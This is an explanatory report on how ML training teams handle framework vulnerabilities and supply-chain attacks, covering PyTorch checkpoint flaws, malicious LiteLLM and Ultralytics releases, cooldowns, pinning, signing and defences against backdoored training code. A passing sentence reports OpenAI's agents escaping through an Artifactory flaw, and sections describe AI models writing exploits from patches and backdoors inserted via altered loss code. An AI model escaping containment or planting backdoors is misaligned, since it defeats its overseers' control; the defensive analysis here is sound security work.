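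Linux distributions can add further delay because they package PyTorch separately. On 19 November 2026, almost ten months after the advisory for CVE-2026-24747, Debian's security tracker still listed the PyTorch packages in two supported releases as vulnerable: trixie (version 2.6.0) and the older bookworm (1.13.1). Debian had classed the flaw as a "minor issue" and planned no separate security update. Its testing and development branches had the fix, in version 2.14.1. But Debian lists even its newest PyTorch package as vulnerable to other flaws, including CVE-2026-136426, a code injection flaw in reading PT2 files (archives of compiled models). Most training teams probably install PyTorch from PyPI, so these delays may affect few of them.

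The best data on individual machines comes from Ollama, a program that serves finished models but does not train them. Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet daily for a year and recorded the version each exposed server reported (*Ollama in the Wild*, 2026). For each of five flaws, they identified the addresses running a vulnerable version at the start and checked them again at the end. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared and the rest were still running a vulnerable version.

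The share of vulnerable servers nevertheless fell for most of the flaws. For one that let users bypass authentication, it dropped from 61% to 41% in two months. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to turnover, as old servers went offline and new ones arrived with newer software. Some servers that seemed to go offline may only have changed address, and people who leave Ollama open to the internet are probably less careful than most training teams. Still, a company's average could mislead in the same way. If the company builds every new container with a patched framework, its average improves each month even while a forgotten container from last year keeps running unpatched.

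### Why upgrades are expensive

A team that wants one security fix usually has to accept many other changes with it. The fix for CVE-2025-32434 came in PyTorch 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 with 3,892 code changes (PyTorch, 2025). With that release, PyTorch also stopped publishing official packages for Conda, a popular installer, so teams that used them had to switch to another source. Teams with their own C++ or CUDA extensions had to rebuild them to use some of the new Linux builds of PyTorch.

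Hardware and drivers impose harder limits. Each PyTorch build uses a particular version of CUDA, which needs a sufficiently recent GPU driver. On a shared cluster, updating the driver can interrupt everyone's jobs, so one team can't decide to do it alone. According to the release notes, PyTorch 2.7 replaced CUDA 12.4 with 12.8, and the PyTorch 2.11 builds for CUDA 12.8 and 12.9 no longer support Volta, a generation of Nvidia GPUs from 2017. A team with Volta GPUs could still move to 2.10, which fixed CVE-2026-24747. If only a later version fixed a flaw, the team would have to find a different build, compile PyTorch itself or replace the GPUs.

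Long training runs also delay patching. Installing a new version doesn't change a Python program that is already running, because the old code is in its memory. The team has to stop the run, install the update, test it and resume from a checkpoint. If 1,000 GPUs that cost $2 an hour each stand idle for a day, the pause costs 1,000 × 24 × $2 = $48,000, not counting the engineers' time or work lost since the last checkpoint. A team may reasonably accept that cost for one serious flaw, but not for every advisory.

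An upgrade can also make training runs harder to compare. A new version may use a faster GPU routine that rounds numbers slightly differently, and these differences can add up over thousands of training steps. Suppose the road-sign team trained a model on the old version and now wants to test a new kind of data on the upgraded one. If accuracy rises by 0.3 percentage points, the team can't tell whether the data or the software caused it. To find out, it has to retrain the first model on the new version. Researchers who want to reproduce a published result have a similar reason to keep the old software.

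Upgrades sometimes change a framework's behavior deliberately. PyTorch 2.7, for example, changed the default device on which the function new_tensor places its result. A script that relied on the old default might run more slowly or fail after the upgrade, although the change had nothing to do with security.

Some teams also wait a few days before installing any release, in case the release itself turns out to be malicious.

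### Old checkpoints and PyTorch 2.6

PyTorch 2.6 shows how a security improvement can give users a reason not to upgrade. The release announcement describes the new default, weights_only=True, as breaking backward compatibility. PyTorch had displayed warnings about the change since version 2.4, and mikaylagawarecki explained it on the developer forum in November 2024, citing the checkpoint attacks at ByteDance as a recent example of the danger.

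Whether an old checkpoint still loads depends on what the training script saved in it.

| Contents of the checkpoint | Result with the new default | Ways to load it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tensors and basic Python types | Loads | No change needed |
| NumPy arrays or special kinds of tensor | Stops with an error | Permit the types named in the error |
| A whole saved model | Stops with an error | Turn weights_only off |

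Suppose the road-sign team's checkpoints contain the weights, the optimiser's state and a NumPy array that records the state of the random-number generator. Under version 2.5.1, ordinary pickle rebuilds everything. Under 2.6, the restricted reader rebuilds the tensors but stops at an instruction to import NumPy's function for rebuilding arrays, which is not in its table. The team can add the function with a setting called safe_globals, but the next attempt may stop at another missing name, so they might have to repeat this several times. A tool called TorchFix can find the places in the team's own code that don't set weights_only explicitly.

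The quick fix, setting `weights_only=False`, makes every old checkpoint load immediately. But it also brings back the danger of unrestricted pickle, and a scanner would still record a successful upgrade. The team would do better to open its own old checkpoints once in a sandbox and save them again with only the types the restricted reader accepts. It could then leave the default on for all future runs.

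Adding the fix to an old version is also hard. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, the user who could not upgrade tried to copy ten changes from version 2.6 into the old code, and the tests for saving and loading then produced a series of errors. The user had picked the changes from the release notes, which aren't instructions for repairing an older version. The ten changes did not include the one that stops torch.load from passing TorchScript archives to the other loader when weights_only is on.

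### How quickly attackers move

Delays in patching matter because attackers can exploit flaws within days of their disclosure. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, compared the dates of flaws' CVE records with the dates CISA listed them as exploited. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days, the median gap was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed between 24% and 30% of these flaws on or before the day of the CVE record, so users had no chance to respond to the record before attacks began.

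Most flaws never appear on CISA's list, so this figure does not show how long attackers take to exploit an average flaw. The 90-day limit also leaves out slow cases. For example, CISA listed the MLflow flaw two days after it was published, but the Ray flaw about nine months after it was fixed.

Other measures show a different trend. Lbath and colleagues cite estimates by the security company Mandiant of the average time from a patch to the first observed attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, and to minus 7 days in 2025, when the first attack came a week before the patch on average. Most of that fall happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Public attack code did not appear sooner in 2026 than in earlier years.

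AI can nevertheless turn a fix into an attack much faster than most teams can install the fix. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write attacks on browser engines within hours. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each release came out. These examples involve browsers rather than training software, but PyTorch's fixes are also public. An attacker with such a model might be able to act before an advisory is published, when teams that rely on advisories don't yet know they need to update.

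AI is also finding more flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 268 CVE records in 2025 that credited an AI system with the discovery, and 2,290 between January and October 2026. The total number of records for January through October grew from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. Since most records don't name the tool that found the flaw, the researchers could not determine how much of this increase AI caused. The share of flaws rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

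This gives training teams more upgrades to consider and maintainers more reports to handle. How many flaws get fixed depends heavily on how they are reported. In the programmes that Lbath and colleagues compared, outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws reported in bulk, but 58% to 94% of those reported in smaller, selected batches. The method of reporting may not be the only cause of this difference, because some of the programmes predate language models and they covered different kinds of software. But a small library for reading scientific data could easily receive more reports than its volunteers can handle.

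### Patches written by AI

AI can also help to clear the backlog. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. OpenAI's Defense Factory, which writes patches for partner organisations, had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes. That rate is impressive, but it includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and a patch can stop one attack while still allowing a similar one.

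*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) looked for coding agents in the fixes behind GitHub's reviewed security advisories. It found 448 advisories with a fix that directly credited an agent. Including 21 with weaker evidence of AI use, 249 of the advisories concerned flaws of high or critical severity. The credits don't show how much of each patch the agent wrote, and agents probably contributed to other fixes without credit.

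These patches did not noticeably speed up alerts. GitHub took an average of 22 days to review the advisories linked to agents, compared with 19 days for other advisories from the same months, and the difference could be due to chance. Writing a patch quickly does little for users whose scanners can't flag the flaw until GitHub has reviewed the advisory.

Training teams may benefit more from AI that backports fixes, meaning it adapts them to old versions. Linux maintainers accepted all the backports submitted by one agent, PortGPT. If an agent could do the same for PyTorch, the user stuck on version 2.1.2 might get the fix without the thousands of other changes in 2.6. A team would still have to test the result and maintain its own version of PyTorch. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a language model working alone introduced new flaws.

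Automating ordinary upgrades can help too. In one study the survey cites, projects accepted 65% of automated security updates, and only 3% broke the build. For training software, a successful build is a weak test, because a new version can compile and still change a model's accuracy. Organisations are also slow to install patches for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Verizon reported that they had fully dealt with only 26% of these flaws in 2025.

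### When is it reasonable to wait?

Many teams argue that they can wait to patch because most flaws in their frameworks are in code they never use. A language model doesn't need OpenCV's BMP reader, for instance, even if some package installs it. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) provides good evidence for this argument. It found that scanners produce many false alerts because they check which packages a project has but not which functions it calls. The researchers ran the software, recorded which functions it used and dismissed alerts about the others, which removed 61.9% of the false alerts.

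It is risky to rely on a tool that doesn't run the program to judge whether a vulnerable function can be reached. A static analyser reads the code and draws a call graph, which maps which functions call which others. If no path leads from the program's starting point to the vulnerable function, the tool reports the function as unreachable. But Python programs often choose which function to call while they run, so the call graph can miss some calls.

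In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) checked whether functions that static analysis judged unreachable would run in two small command-line programs. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, 113 of the 123 functions judged unreachable ran when the researchers used the program. In Sublist3r, which finds web addresses, 19 of 24 ran. Adding four missing calls to asciinema's call graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. The analysis had also dismissed five security warnings in asciinema, all in functions that ran.

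Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski picked programs for which two call graphs disagreed, so these error rates are probably higher than usual. But the gaps came from common Python features, such as passing a class to a function or using a "with" block to handle setup and cleanup. Training scripts routinely use both, for example to choose an optimiser from a settings file or to turn off gradients while testing a model.

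Analysers that cover only Python can also miss flaws in the compiled libraries that Python packages include. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) traced calls from Python into this compiled code. In 39 packages, which together have more than 47 million downloads a month, it found a path from the package's Python code to a flawed function in an included library. A team can't dismiss such a flaw as unused code, although the path doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit it.

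Almost every PyTorch training job calls torch.load, so a team's exposure to a checkpoint flaw depends on who could have written the files it loads, not on whether the vulnerable code runs. The reply to the user of version 2.1.2 was right that CVE-2025-32434 doesn't matter to a team that loads only trusted files. But the team has to be sure that nobody else can write to its checkpoint folder and that no colleague will later start training from a downloaded model.

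A simple calculation can help with the decision. Waiting is cheaper if

p × L < C,

where p is the chance of a break-in through the flaw during the wait, L is the loss it would cause and C is the extra cost of upgrading now. With the $48,000 pause from the earlier example and a possible loss of $5 million, waiting makes sense if p is below about 1%. A flaw that can only crash a job through an unusual function argument is probably far below that. For an exposed Ray cluster without a login, which attackers were already searching for, p would be far higher. Neither CVSS nor EPSS estimates p for a particular team.

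L is harder to estimate for poisoning than for theft, because a backdoor may go unnoticed until long after the model is in use. The calculation also assumes that the team can control when it takes the risk. A long run that has already loaded its checkpoint is safe from a flaw in torch.load until it loads another, so the team could plan to upgrade at the next scheduled stop. But if the run crashes before then and restarts automatically, it will use the unpatched version to load a checkpoint.

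## Can an update itself bring in malicious code?

Upgrading protects a team only if the new version contains what the maintainers meant to publish. Attackers have inserted malicious code into releases of popular AI packages, and the people who updated fastest were the most likely to install it. A release that no one has tampered with can also introduce a new flaw, as Transformers 4.56.0 did with the bypass of trust_remote_code.

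### How a package name becomes running code

When an engineer types `pip install litellm`, pip looks up the files PyPI holds under that name. It picks the newest version unless the engineer specifies one, then chooses the file that suits the machine's operating system and Python version. It does the same for every dependency. If a suitable version is already installed, pip keeps it, but a container build often starts with nothing installed, so the same command can fetch different code from one day to the next.

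Next, pip unpacks the files into the folder where Python keeps its packages. Some packages run a build script at this point, but most code runs later, when a program imports the package. However, each time Python starts, it looks in that folder for files whose names end in .pth and can run commands from them. A package that installs such a file can run code in every Python program in the same environment, including programs that never use the package.

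By default, pip installs whatever is published under a package's name. An attacker can exploit this by registering the name on an index that takes precedence, stealing the maintainers' upload credentials, or taking over the system that builds their releases.

### A name on two indexes

In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI with the same name as torchtriton, a package that PyTorch's nightly builds of unfinished code depended on. The maintainers kept the real torchtriton on their own index, but PyTorch explained that PyPI took precedence, so pip installed the malicious package. Anyone who installed the Linux nightly builds with pip between 25 and 30 December could have received it. Infosecurity Magazine reported more than 2,300 downloads.

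The malicious program ran only when a script imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. It then collected environment variables, the keys for logging in to other machines and the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder. It sent them out in DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses. The program skipped files larger than about 100 kilobytes, so it would have missed most checkpoints but few training scripts.

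According to the security company Wiz (2022), the person who made the package denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. PyTorch's maintainers switched to a dependency called pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. The incident did not affect the stable versions of PyTorch.

### A stolen token: LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway to language models, not a training tool, but a training team might use it to have a language model label data or grade answers. Other packages can also install it as a dependency without the team noticing. If LiteLLM shares an environment with the training script, a malicious startup file in it runs inside the training job too, with access to the same data and checkpoints.

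The March attack began with Trivy, Aqua's security scanner. Aqua had replaced its credentials after an earlier break-in, but not all at once. Aqua believes the intruder could have used a still-valid old token to steal the new credentials. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* attributes the attacks to TeamPCP, a criminal group that compromised Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy in the same environment as its other build steps, and the compromised scanner exposed the token for uploading to PyPI.

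On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI, so they did not have to change its source code on GitHub. Both versions stole credentials, and 1.82.8 also installed a .pth file. A mistake in this file made Python processes multiply until the machine crashed, according to Integrity360. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, noticed the crash and raised the alarm. Without the mistake, the attack might have lasted longer.

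LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which is probably more reliable because PyPI's staff run the registry and published a timeline. They counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 152 minutes, so PyPI's staff estimated that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies.

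### A hijacked pipeline: LiteLLM in October 2026

LiteLLM's developers tightened their release process after March. They adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces long-lived upload tokens with ones that expire quickly. They also signed their container images. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, they let only an account tied to one office laptop publish a release.

On 21 October, this improved system published malware anyway. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) trace the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at the company put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff soon spotted the error and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

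An attacker used the key on 10 October and found a GitHub token inside the tool. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so it gave the attacker full control of all the company's repositories. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and tried to make the release system fetch code from a different repository. That change needed an approval the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to turn off the restriction.

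The attacker got around the office laptop rule because, earlier that week, the company had temporarily allowed any two engineers to trigger and approve a release so that it could deliver bug fixes more often. The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could also have used the owner's token to remove the laptop rule, though this might have attracted attention.

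LiteLLM version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The malicious container images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry. Pinning exact versions inside the image gave no protection this time, since the image itself was malicious.

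The package again used Python's startup files. Even running pip to find out which version was installed would start the malware, so LiteLLM's developers told users to delete the files from the command line first. Users who upgraded to a clean version still had to replace every password and key the malware could have read.

### Malicious releases of training packages

Attackers have also compromised training packages. In December 2024, they released four malicious versions of Ultralytics that contained cryptocurrency miners. Socket, a security company, explains that the attackers produced two of them by tampering with a cache of files that the project's build system reused between builds. They uploaded the other two with a stolen token.

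Two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a framework that handles the repetitive parts of a PyTorch training script, appeared on 30 April 2026. Its developers confirmed that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that seemed designed to steal credentials, and advised users to return to 2.6.1. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the incident to a compromised publisher account and adds that the code also published infected versions of packages. The developers' notice, last updated on 12 May, still described the cause as under investigation.

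That notice is in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), dated 29 June, two months after the attack. Both malicious versions appear in its text, but its list of affected versions contains only 2.6.3. A scanner that relied on the list would miss a machine with 2.6.2.

Two other cases involved packages for using models. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, which connects programs to Mistral's language models. In November they hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework package and released two malicious versions in about half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). Like the LiteLLM malware, the code in these versions stole logins. None of these attacks is known to have altered a model, although code in a package such as PyTorch Lightning runs during training and could do so.

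### The conflict between fast and slow updates

A team that installs every release at once closes known flaws quickly but is exposed to every malicious release. Waiting reduces that exposure but leaves known flaws open longer. Most of these malicious releases disappeared within hours, however, while known flaws stay dangerous until someone patches them.

| Malicious release | How the attacker published it | Time available |
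|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Same name on another index | About five days |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, 2024 | Tampered build cache | About 12 hours |
| Ultralytics 8.3.42, 2024 | Tampered build cache | 1 hour |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45, 2024 | Stolen token | About 8 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | Stolen token | About 2.5 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | Hijacked pipeline | 1 hour 44 minutes |

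The Ultralytics times come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). A team that waited one day before installing anything would have avoided every release in the table except torchtriton, and waiting seven days would have avoided that too. People who use nightly builds can't really wait, since they want the latest code.

Suppose the road-sign team's software has 12 security advisories a year, each published with a fix. One flaw left unpatched for one day counts as one flaw-day. If the team waits 7 days before installing each fix, it accumulates 12 × 7 = 84 flaw-days a year. If it updates once a quarter instead, a fix waits 45 days on average, because it can come out at any point in a period of about 90 days, and the total rises to 12 × 45 = 540 flaw-days.

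Waiting seven days before installing new releases protects against malicious ones better than updating quarterly does. Suppose a malicious release is available for 2.5 hours. A team that builds a container from the newest versions at a random time each day has about a 10% chance of installing it (2.5 / 24). A team that does this once a quarter has about a 0.1% chance, since there are 2,160 hours in 90 days. A team with a seven-day wait has no chance of installing it, and has less than a sixth of the quarterly team's flaw-days.

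Flaw-days count all flaws equally, so the example understates the danger of waiting when attackers are already using a flaw. Because AI agents can turn a public patch into an attack before users upgrade, LiteLLM has announced a private registry that will give organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before the public gets them. Everyone else will have to wait longer for those fixes.

Delaying updates out of caution can also leave a company running software with bugs that have already been fixed. After its experience in March, FutureSearch got into the habit of staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM. It later deployed an older version containing a bug that disrupted its billing, even though LiteLLM's developers had fixed that bug three weeks before the deployment.

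### Pinning and internal mirrors

Pinning means fixing the exact version, and ideally the hash, of every package. A lock file records these for the whole environment, including indirect dependencies. Each build then installs the same files, and a new malicious release has no effect until someone updates the lock file. Pinning doesn't verify that those files are safe. If an engineer had created a lock file at noon on 21 October, it could have recorded the malicious LiteLLM release and its hash, and every later build would have tried to install it.

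The hash matters because one version can have several files for different systems, and maintainers can add more after the release. An attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious file to a trusted old version. If that file suited a machine better than the existing ones, pip would install it, even for a team that had pinned the version number. A lock file with hashes would make pip reject it. The common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so PyPI's staff don't regard its output as a lock file.

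PyPI closed most of this gap in July 2026. Maintainers can no longer add files to a release more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). PyPI's staff knew of no attack that had used this method, but thought attackers might not have noticed it. Some projects had added files late to support new versions of Python, but the staff found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. An attacker can still add a file during the first two weeks, and PyPI's staff advise users not to rely on the rule yet, so hashes remain necessary.

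An internal mirror is a server where a company keeps its own copies of packages. Training machines install from the mirror and have no connection to PyPI, so an attacker can't get a package onto them just by registering it on PyPI under the same name as an internal one. This works only if the mirror keeps the company's own package names separate from public ones. A mirror that copies new releases automatically will also copy malicious ones, and may keep serving them after PyPI has removed them, so someone has to approve new versions and delete bad ones. The mirror's own software also needs patches, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped through a flaw in Artifactory.

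### Waiting periods and their exceptions

Installers can now delay installing new releases. uv can be set to ignore releases younger than a chosen age, and *pip v26.1 adds support for relative dependency cooldowns* (Larson, 2026) announced the same option for pip. PyPI's staff use three days as their example. GitHub's Dependabot also waits three days by default before it proposes an update. Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* quotes GitHub as saying that this gets users "past the window where most of these attacks live".

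Dependabot doesn't apply the wait to security updates. This exception is sensible, but it works only once somebody has labelled the release as a security fix, and GitHub's reviews of advisories can take weeks. Until then, Dependabot treats the fix like any other release, so keeping the general wait short matters more than the exception. For example, a team with a seven-day wait could have installed PyTorch 2.6.0 ten weeks before the advisory for the flaw that release fixed.

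A team that skips the wait should install the exact version named in the advisory, not the newest one. For the MLflow flaw that CISA listed in August 2026, that version was 3.15.0. If an attacker had published a malicious 3.15.1 an hour before the team updated, the team would not have installed it.

Waiting to install an update works only if someone else finds the malware first, as Willison acknowledges in recommending it. If everyone waited a week, no user would notice a crash on the first day, and discovery would depend on the researchers who scan new packages. PyPI already works with such researchers, so a general wait would probably still help. It would help less against poisoning, because a release that quietly changed how a framework computes its loss would give a scanner much less to find than the LiteLLM malware, which crashed machines or copied passwords. Such a release could easily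 go undetected for more than seven days.

### What signed provenance can prove

Provenance is a record of where a package came from and how it was built. PyPI lets maintainers publish this record as an attestation, a signed statement that links a file to the workflow that published it. Users can check the signature to see whether the file came from the project's usual release process. This would help against an attacker who uploads a file directly with a stolen token, as in March, if the project normally publishes attestations and users notice that one is missing.

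Provenance signing did not stop the first malicious Ultralytics releases. The company's chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack had bypassed PyPI's signing system. Socket reports that William Woodruff, an engineer whose company helped to build the system, disagreed, pointing out that the project's own workflow had produced valid attestations for the malicious files. The signatures correctly showed which workflow had published the files, but could not show that an attacker had tampered with its cache. According to PyPI (2024), the signatures later helped investigators quickly rule out a stolen upload token for those releases and turn to the build process.

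LiteLLM's October release had the same weakness. The attacker used the company's real release system to build, sign and publish the malware, so anyone who checked only for a valid signature would have accepted it. The container image's build records listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, but the real repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. A program that checked for an exact match could have rejected the image, but a person skimming the records might well have missed the difference.

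Since 15 November, LiteLLM's developers have signed releases without a stored key, according to LiteLLM, which leaves no key for an attacker to steal. But the October attacker didn't need to steal a key, because the release system itself signed the malware.

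## What protects training when a patch is missing or late?

A patch stops attackers from using a flaw again, but any backdoor they have already planted stays in the model's weights.

Flaws in a model's weights are also harder to fix than flaws in code. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) explains that programmers can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, but a model's behaviour comes from its data, so there is rarely a single mistake to correct. Partial fixes can make a model much less accurate and give it little protection. The winning entry in a competition to protect image classifiers from subtle noise lowered accuracy from 79% to 62%, and the noise still fooled the classifier more than half the time. Developers therefore leave some known flaws alone. OpenAI noticed a bug that affected GPT-3 but decided it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining the model, which would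 have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

Lohn and Hoffman add that models often differ from one user to the next, so a version number can't show whose model has the flaw. They also argue that attacks on models tend to be unreliable outside the lab. That argument is less reassuring for backdoors, because the attacker trains the model to respond to the trigger. In tests by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the backdoors in the object-recognition and film-review models worked at least 98% of the time.

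Nguyen and colleagues sampled 753 posts from 312,868 developer security discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub, and found that problems with models and data often had no concrete solution. If an attacker uses an ordinary framework bug to poison a model, retraining may therefore be the only reliable fix, so it makes sense to limit what an attacker can do before the patch arrives.

### Protections in the order of a training run

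The road-sign team can convert the downloaded model to safetensors before training, using a separate sandbox with no passwords, internet connection or access to the training data, then erase the sandbox. This confines any code hidden in a checkpoint or configuration file to that environment, though it can't remove a backdoor from the weights. The conversion takes little work for a common model design, but if the model needs its own Python files, an engineer has to review or rewrite them.

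The software that reads the dataset can also run in a separate job, which decodes the pictures and writes plain arrays of numbers for the training job to use. The arrays for a million pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, take up about 150 GB. The decoding job needs permission only to read the incoming files and write to one folder. At Hugging Face, the worker that opened the malicious HDF5 file held passwords and could contact the internet. Without the passwords and internet access, the file could still have exposed other local files, but the agents would have had a much harder time going further. An attacker who takes over the decoding job can still alter whatever it writes, so it is safer to process each supplier's files in a separate job.

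A training job should be able to read the dataset but not change it, and to add checkpoints but not overwrite old ones. An intruder in one job then can't poison another team's data or destroy the record of earlier versions of the model. Making the installed software read-only and withholding administrator rights would also have blocked the method that ByteDance's engineers describe, in which scripts replaced PyTorch's own files. The main drawback is inconvenience, because engineers can't correct a label or install a package in the middle of a run, and someone has to maintain the permissions. These restrictions also don't stop malicious code inside the job from changing a batch in memory.

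Schedulers and trackers should be on a private network and require a login. The network keeps out strangers like the ShadowRay attackers, and the login helps against attacks from inside, which can come through an engineer's browser. Engineers working from home then need a secure connection to the network. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a similar approach called Zero Trust, in which services check each request wherever it comes from. It also recommends secure enclaves, which are areas of a computer that protect data during processing. An enclave can protect data from other programs on the machine, but not from a malicious library that the team installs inside it.

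The same guidance recommends signing the original dataset and having each person who changes it sign the new version. An append-only record, which nobody can edit afterwards, tracks the changes. The training job checks the database's certificate when it opens the data, and if the check fails, the team stops the run and audits the database. Reading 10 terabytes to compute hashes takes almost three hours at one gigabyte per second, though several machines can share the work.

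Checkpoints also need their signatures checked, since a job that restarts after a crash may otherwise load a file that an attacker has swapped. The signing key has to stay outside the job, or an attacker who breaks into the job could sign the replacement. A separate service could record each checkpoint's hash as it arrives, which would detect later changes but not poison already in the checkpoint.

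### Testing the loss code by its values

Code review and tests can catch some changes to the training code that permissions can't prevent, such as a malicious contribution to a library. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that popular projects tested only the shape of the loss, but a test can also check its value. Suppose a model gives three road signs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The usual loss for such a model, cross-entropy, is −ln 0.7, or about 0.357. Now suppose altered code adds a copy of the picture with a trigger, to which the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.01. With equal coefficients, the code returns

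0.5 × 0.357 + 0.5 × 4.605 = 2.48.

A test that checks only the result's shape passes in both cases, because both results are single numbers, but a test that checks for 0.357, within a small rounding tolerance, fails on the second.

Such tests are harder to write for a full model on a GPU, where results vary with the hardware and random numbers, but a small example with fixed inputs avoids most of this. An attacker can also delay the attack until after a short test has finished. One version of the blind attack monitors recent losses and adds the backdoor only once they have levelled off, so a test on a single batch might miss it. The attack on fine-tuning by Li and colleagues added a term to the loss that was always zero but still had a gradient, so a test has to check the gradients as well as the loss value.

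Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a stronger check based on the computational graph, a record of the operations that lead from the model's input to its loss. Their attack needs an extra forward pass, which changes the graph. An expert inspects and signs the correct graph. The training script then compares the actual graph with the signed one at every step, because an attack on only some steps can still work.

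This defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code, not the signed graph. Malicious code in the data loader could swap documents without changing the graph, and an intruder who can run commands in the job could turn off the comparison. The expert also has to approve a new graph whenever the model's design changes.

### What a signature proves

A team that finishes training can sign the model so that others can detect later changes. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the signing tool hashes each of the model's files and lists the hashes in a manifest. The signature covers the manifest, so it can also reveal tampering with the configuration and tokenizer files, which safetensors does not protect. The open-source security group OpenSSF (2025) has a specification for such signatures, with contributors from Google, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft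 and other companies.

The recommended method uses Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login identity so the developer doesn't have to look after a long-lived key. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a tool that requires the person checking a model to state whose signature they expect. This matters because an attacker can produce a valid signature under a different name.

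Google (2025) recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it to a hub, when a company chooses it for an application, and when another team uses it as a starting point for training. A swap like the one Hawkins made on SageMaker would fail the check. But Google's guarantee holds only "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy". If malicious code planted a backdoor during training, the team would sign the poisoned weights, and they would pass every later check because nobody had changed them since signing.

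Google (2023) acknowledged that a signature can't verify everything about a model, and proposed adding provenance under SLSA, a specification for recording how software was built. For a training run, a useful record would include hashes of the container, dataset, starting checkpoint and settings. Sharif points out in a draft internet standard that Sigstore's model signatures don't cover the origin of the training data. The SciPy talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) describes the OpenSSF project's work to extend its method to datasets.

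Even a complete record of this kind can't prove what happened inside a compromised job. It might list the right dataset and PyTorch version while code from a malicious checkpoint changed the batches in memory. The record is most useful later, when an advisory appears and the team needs to know which runs used the affected software. Google expects tamper-proof records to automate much of this work.

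### Which models to keep after an advisory

Suppose the road-sign team reads the advisory for CVE-2026-24747, the memory flaw in PyTorch's restricted reader that version 2.10.0 fixed. Before upgrading, the team should save job logs, login and network records, container images, checkpoints and any outside files the jobs opened, because rebuilding containers can destroy this evidence. The copies should go to storage that the training accounts can't change.

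The team then determines which runs used an affected version and whether an untrusted file could have reached the vulnerable code. It opens the outside checkpoints on an isolated machine and checks that each tensor's stated size matches its data and that the files contain no unexpected instructions.

| Model | PyTorch version | What the run loaded | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.10.0 | A downloaded checkpoint | Accept, as far as this flaw is concerned |
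| B | 2.9.1 | Only the team's own checkpoints, from a protected folder | Accept and record why |
| C | 2.9.1 | A downloaded checkpoint with no sign of an attack | Test the model, then decide |
| D | 2.9.1 | A malicious checkpoint, opened on day 15 of 20 | Resume from day 14 |
| E | 2.9.1 | A malicious checkpoint, opened at the start | Retrain from a trusted starting point |

At $48,000 a day, the rate in the earlier example with 1,000 GPUs, retraining model E for 20 days would cost $960,000, while resuming model D from day 14 would cost $288,000. Resuming is safe only if the old checkpoint's hash matches a record the intruder couldn't change and the logs show no earlier break-in. The team also has to use clean machines, replace any passwords the job could read, and check the other jobs those passwords could reach.

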